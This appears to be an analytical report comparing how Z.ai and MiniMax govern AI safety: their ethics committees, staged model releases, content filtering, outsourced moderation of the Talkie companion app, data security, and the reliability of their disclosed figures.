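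Z.ai's ethics committee conducts "pre-approval reviews", which suggests that it can reject a model. That is more than ByteDance has disclosed about its new safety department. But Z.ai doesn't name the members, describe what happens if an executive disagrees with them, or report any rejections. There is grade 2 evidence that the committee exists but only grade 1 evidence that it does its job.

Neither body is a board committee. The closest board committee covers both sustainability and strategy, so the three directors who monitor ethical risks also review major investments and growth plans. In March 2026 Z.ai was still planning the working group that would report to them. Z.ai counted the 79 proposals its board considered at 15 meetings in 2025, and it could also count how many models the ethics committee reviewed, sent back and refused.

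Z.ai's internal auditors look at finances, internal controls and efficiency, with a focus on fraud. The company reports four audits of departing senior managers but no audits of model releases.

### Committees at MiniMax

MiniMax lists AI ethics review among its "core capabilities" and describes strict reviews at a project's start, launch and end, but doesn't say who conducts them. The board has committees for audit, pay, nominations and corporate governance, and the audit committee also oversees environmental, social and governance risks.

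Like Z.ai, MiniMax uses the three-lines model. Its business teams are the first line, the legal team is the second and internal audit is the third. Lawyers can judge whether a product breaks a rule, but they probably can't rerun a test of a model's dangerous abilities. MiniMax also says in one account that internal audit independently evaluates the risk system, and in another that it helps design that system, which would mean the auditors were checking their own work.

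MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, is its chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. He is also a controlling shareholder, with shares that carry ten votes each on most matters. Someone who objects to a launch may therefore face the same person as technical lead, decision-maker and head of the board. But the arrangement makes it clear who is responsible, and Yan could stop a product quickly. Independent directors have some protection because all shares carry one vote each when shareholders appoint or remove them.

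MiniMax's published policy for staff who want to raise a concern is better than Z.ai's. Staff can write anonymously, and can go straight to the chair of the audit committee if their manager has a conflict of interest. MiniMax bans retaliation and states that confidentiality agreements don't prevent staff from reporting to regulators. The policy covers "financial, compliance, and other matters", so an engineer worried about a model should be able to use it. Z.ai also promises anonymity, but describes its channel as a way to report corruption.

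### Testing and the release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai cleans its training data several times to remove personal information and inappropriate material. Two levels of reviewers check the work of its labelling team, in what the company calls "100% accuracy verification". This probably means someone checks every label, rather than that every label is correct, since no large set of human judgements is free of mistakes. China's standard already requires a reviewer to approve every safety label, so Z.ai may be doing little more than complying with it.

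Part of this work is political. Z.ai gives mainstream media more weight in its training data and bases its labelling rules on "core socialist values". This fits Alex Colville's finding that a Zhipu model denied that Taiwan had ever democratised. Z.ai discloses these practices, which helps foreign customers decide whether to use the model.

Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it has 20 to 30 technical safety staff, about 2% to 3% of the 937 employees it had at the end of 2025. Z.ai doesn't explain which jobs it counted. MiniMax reports 415 full-time employees but doesn't say how many work on safety.

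As of mid-2026, Z.ai had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul in 2024. It does set "red lines" that prohibit customers from using its technology for lethal autonomous weapons or for surveillance that violates privacy. But the Seoul commitments concern a model's capabilities and the point at which its developer must stop. The red lines don't cover what Z.ai's own staff should do if a new model turns out to be dangerous.

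China's mandatory testing gives Z.ai a partial defence. The company can't legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without a security assessment and a filing, so its lack of a framework doesn't mean that nobody tested its models. But the assessment concentrates on harmful answers, and the framework Z.ai volunteered to publish would also have to cover dangerous abilities.

The release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 is more encouraging, because Z.ai gave people access in stages instead of all at once. A staged release lets a developer find problems while few people are affected, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks. A company can also stage a release just to ration computing power or reward paying customers. A stage counts as a release gate only if it has a test that could have delayed the next stage, and outsiders don't know whether GLM-5.3 had such tests. If the last stage is a public download,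 that stage matters most, because the developer can't reverse it.

MiniMax had not published a framework by November 2025 either, although it had joined the Seoul commitments after the summit. It describes its approach as "security-first model R&D" but gives no test results. In its prospectus, it acknowledged that it updates products frequently, sometimes on a tight schedule, and that some flaws appear only after people start using an update. An outsider should ask which updates MiniMax retests before release.

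### Content review

Z.ai combines automated review of all content with human review of selected cases. It has a list of more than 500,000 sensitive terms and a "Blue Team" that attacks the system to find weaknesses. The list is 50 times the minimum length in China's standard, but its length doesn't show that the filter is accurate. Z.ai doesn't publish the filter's false-positive rate or the share of harmful requests it misses.

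The filter may also be missing in many places where people run Z.ai's models. The company installs models on customers' own computers, and people had downloaded its open models more than 45 million times by late 2025. A business that buys an installation on its own computers should ask whether it includes a filter and who updates the list of terms.

Z.ai also monitors public opinion around the clock. This could reveal harmful answers that users are sharing online, but a company would do the same to protect its reputation. Counting the corrections prompted by this monitoring would show which purpose it serves.

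MiniMax says it uses "automatic screening plus manual review" and has clarified its rules for inappropriate content, "such as vulgarity and infringement". It prioritizes user reports and sets time limits for handling complaints, but doesn't disclose the limits. These controls are ordinary for a social app but less suited to a companion app, where much of the risk comes from long private conversations.

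### Talkie and outsourced moderation

People use Talkie to talk with AI characters, often for companionship. Before listing, MiniMax warned that people could misuse AI products in ways that encourage self-harm or "undue emotional dependence", particularly among minors. It noted that some AI companies had faced lawsuits over claims that their chatbots contributed to self-harm or suicide. MiniMax didn't report that Talkie had caused a suicide or an injury.

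A filter that checks one message at a time can't easily detect dependence. A hundred affectionate messages may each be harmless while the user gradually stops seeing friends. A company would have to look at patterns across an account, such as how long someone talks each night, and decide when to suggest a break or offer help. It would also need a way to recognise children without collecting too much information about everyone else.

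MiniMax may do some of this, but the product-responsibility section of its sustainability report doesn't mention minors, self-harm or emotional dependence, even though the company had warned investors about all three months earlier. That omission is a good reason to ask the company about these risks, which affect Talkie's users more than its investors.

MiniMax also outsources content moderation. This is understandable for a company with roughly 66,000 monthly users per full-time employee, and a specialist contractor may have more moderators who speak the users' languages. The figure of 415 employees therefore leaves out people who do important safety work.

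The disadvantage of contracting out moderation is that MiniMax has less direct control over decisions about vulnerable users. The company rates its suppliers on quality, punctuality, price and speed of response. A moderator who must work quickly and cheaply may close a difficult case too soon. An assessor should ask who writes the moderators' instructions, how often MiniMax checks their decisions, and how a moderator can reach someone at the company when a user seems to be in danger. Moderators also read private conversations, so the contractor's security matters as much as MiniMax's own.

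Apple gave no reason for removing Talkie, and MiniMax said that, as far as it knew, the cause was neither a product defect nor anything illegal. The removal therefore doesn't prove that the app was unsafe. While the app was unavailable, MiniMax changed some features "to enhance its risk management and user experience", and an updated version returned in mid-February 2025. Outsiders don't know what worried Apple or what MiniMax changed, so they can't tell whether the changes solved the problem.

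### Data security

Z.ai has stronger paperwork than MiniMax. It reports certificates for information security, privacy and AI management, and it has had outsiders rate its handling of data. An assessor should check the security certificate, because Z.ai lists it under the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, and certificates under that edition were due to lapse at the end of October 2025. The company may have renewed the certificate but still list the old edition. The issuing body could confirm whether it was renewed and which parts of the business it covers.

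In November 2025 Z.ai held drills for a data leak, tampering with core data, a database break-in and phishing. It found weaknesses, listed them and assigned specific people to fix them. Admitting these weaknesses makes Z.ai's account more believable, but the account would be much stronger if the company published how many remained six months later.

Z.ai also states that it had no data breaches or cybersecurity incidents in 2025. MiniMax says only that it had no "material" breaches, which doesn't rule out smaller ones. Z.ai's claim is easier to disprove, but Z.ai doesn't define "incident", and a company that failed to notice an intruder could make the same claim in good faith.

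In May 2025 China's National Cybersecurity Notification Centre named Zhipu's chatbot app among dozens that broke rules on personal information, because the app collected more than users had authorised. The finding counts against Z.ai's promise to collect only what it needs, but the company's statement can still be true, because collecting too much data isn't a breach. Z.ai reported that outside specialists trained its staff in app privacy during 2025 and that this helped it correct several products, but it doesn't say whether the training came before or after the finding.

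MiniMax says it has encryption, access controls, regular backups and data protection officers. It stores the data of Chinese and overseas users separately and, on its lawyers' advice, says that it transfers no personal data between mainland China and other countries. These claims are grade 1.

The best evidence about MiniMax's data controls is still Dragos's test with planted links. Systems that Reuters identified as MiniMax's opened links even from requests that specified no retention. They did so in 2026, which doesn't contradict MiniMax's claim about breaches because that claim covers 2025.

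MiniMax says its security monitoring opened the links automatically. This explanation is worth taking seriously because it is specific and the company admits storing something. But it is grade 1 evidence until someone checks it, while the visits are grade 3.

### Can readers trust the numbers?

Some of Z.ai's staff figures appear to have been calculated rather than counted. The company reports 37,480 training attendances in 2025, which is exactly its 937 employees multiplied by its 40 training sessions. For that to be a real count, every employee would have had to attend every session, in a year when 445 people left.

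The turnover rate has a similar problem. By Z.ai's formula, 445 departures and a rate of 28.64% imply an average workforce of about 1,550. But the company reports 1,094 permanent staff during the year and 937 employees at the end of it. Against either number, turnover was above 40%. High turnover matters for safety because a team of 20 to 30 specialists can lose much of its experience in a year.

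These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the report's figures carefully, though not that Z.ai invented its controls. A customer who relies on the 500,000 terms or the drills should therefore ask for the underlying records.

Z.ai's figure for data-security training looks more like a real count. It reports 32 attendances, so at most 3.4% of its staff attended. The sessions were for people in key positions, so the low number isn't necessarily a failure. Z.ai also reports that only 30% of its approved suppliers had signed the integrity agreement it requires of all of them. It deserves credit for disclosing this gap between rule and practice.

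### The completed assessment

The table combines the filings with what has become public since, up to early December 2026.

| Control | Company | Claim | Best source | Grade | Contrary evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Z.ai | An ethics committee reviews models before development and launch | Sustainability report | 2 for its existence, 1 for its work | None found | Members, refusals, who can override it |
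| | MiniMax | Ethics and security reviews from project start to discontinuation | Sustainability report | 1 | None found | Who reviews and who decides |
| Pre-release work | Z.ai | Cleaned data, checked labels, staged release of GLM-5.3 | Sustainability report; the release itself | 1, or 2 for the staging | No safety framework by mid-2026 | Test results, and what decided each stage |
| | MiniMax | "Security-first" development | Sustainability report | 1 | No framework by November 2025; the studios' lawsuit, still unproven | Which tests it runs, and the results |
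| Filter | Z.ai | 500,000 terms, with automated and human review | Sustainability report | 2 | A false answer about Taiwan, possibly from training | Error rates; cover for customers' own installations |
| | MiniMax | Automatic screening and human review | Sustainability report | 1 | Apple's removal of Talkie, cause unknown | Error rates, moderators' instructions, protection of minors |
| Data security | Z.ai | Certified systems; no breaches in 2025 | Certificates | 2, or 3 if the issuers confirm scope and date | The May 2025 finding on excessive data collection | Results of break-in tests |
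| | MiniMax | Encryption, access control, minimal collection | Sustainability report | 1 | Dragos's link visits | Who made the visits, and what else MiniMax kept |
| Incident handling | Z.ai | Three-tier emergency plan, drills, a policy of notifying regulators | Sustainability report; survey answer | 2 for the drills, 1 for the rest | None found | Which events it reports, and how quickly |
| | MiniMax | Serious events go straight to management; link collection switched off | Statement of November 24, 2026 | 1 | Dragos found the problem first | Whether the fix covers every route |

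Z.ai appears to have a real programme for data security and content review, with named bodies, certificates and drills. There is much less evidence that anyone there can stop a dangerous model. MiniMax's programme is mostly unknown, and the strongest independent evidence about it is unfavourable. A law firm that wants to send confidential prompts should give that evidence more weight than everything else in MiniMax's rows. A parent deciding about Talkie should care more about the missing information on minors.

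### If silence counts as absence

Ten questions show how much the comparison of Z.ai and MiniMax depends on how a rater scores practices a company doesn't mention. A "yes" here means only that the company says it follows the practice.

| Question | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Does a named body review models before launch? | Yes | Unknown |
| Can that body stop a launch if executives disagree? | Unknown | Unknown |
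| Has the company published a safety framework? | No | No |
| Does a team attack the system to find weaknesses? | Yes | Unknown |
| Do both software and people review content? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the company measure its filter's mistakes? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has an outside body certified its data security? | Yes | Unknown |
| Does it hold drills for data incidents? | Yes | Unknown |
| Does it have a procedure for retiring a product or model? | Yes | Yes |
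| Can staff report any concern anonymously to a board committee? | Unknown | Yes |

Z.ai scores 6 out of 10 and MiniMax scores 3 if every "unknown" counts as a "no", but both score 9 if every "unknown" counts as a "yes". The ranges overlap, so the documents alone don't prove that Z.ai follows more of these practices.

The harsh reading is almost certainly wrong in places. MiniMax must have tested its Chinese services in some form for the mandatory security assessment, and a company with more than a million paying users has very probably measured its filter's mistakes. But the generous reading rewards a company for revealing nothing. MiniMax could answer several of the questions on one page without helping an attacker or a competitor.

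A buyer may reasonably use the harsh reading for a decision that is hard to reverse, such as sending medical records to a supplier. The buyer should still record the reason as "not shown" rather than "not done".

### Five answers that would change the verdict

1. **An independent report on MiniMax's link visits.** If Dragos's network records support MiniMax's account, this becomes a badly designed security tool that the company has switched off. If another party made the visits, no customer should send MiniMax confidential material until it finds out who.

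2. **Z.ai's decision record for GLM-5.3.** It should name the person who approved each stage, the tests the model had passed by then, and any objections. A stage that Z.ai delayed because of a bad result would be the first good evidence that its ethics committee, or anyone else, can hold back a model.

3. **MiniMax's safety figures for Talkie and Xingye.** The most useful would be the share of conversations about self-harm that the system misses, the time a moderator takes to respond, and the number of users it has identified as minors. Good figures would answer the most serious concern about the company. If MiniMax has never collected them, the concern is justified.

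4. **The framework that each company promised under the Seoul commitments.** It would need thresholds for dangerous abilities and a named person who must act when a model crosses one. Either company could instead explain why it no longer intends to publish a framework, which would at least let customers stop waiting.

5. **Each company's latest security assessment for the Chinese regulator.** Customers would need the score for each risk and the number of attempts before the model passed. These results already exist, so sharing them in confidence would cost little. They would also show how much of each company's testing concerns politics and how much concerns physical harm.
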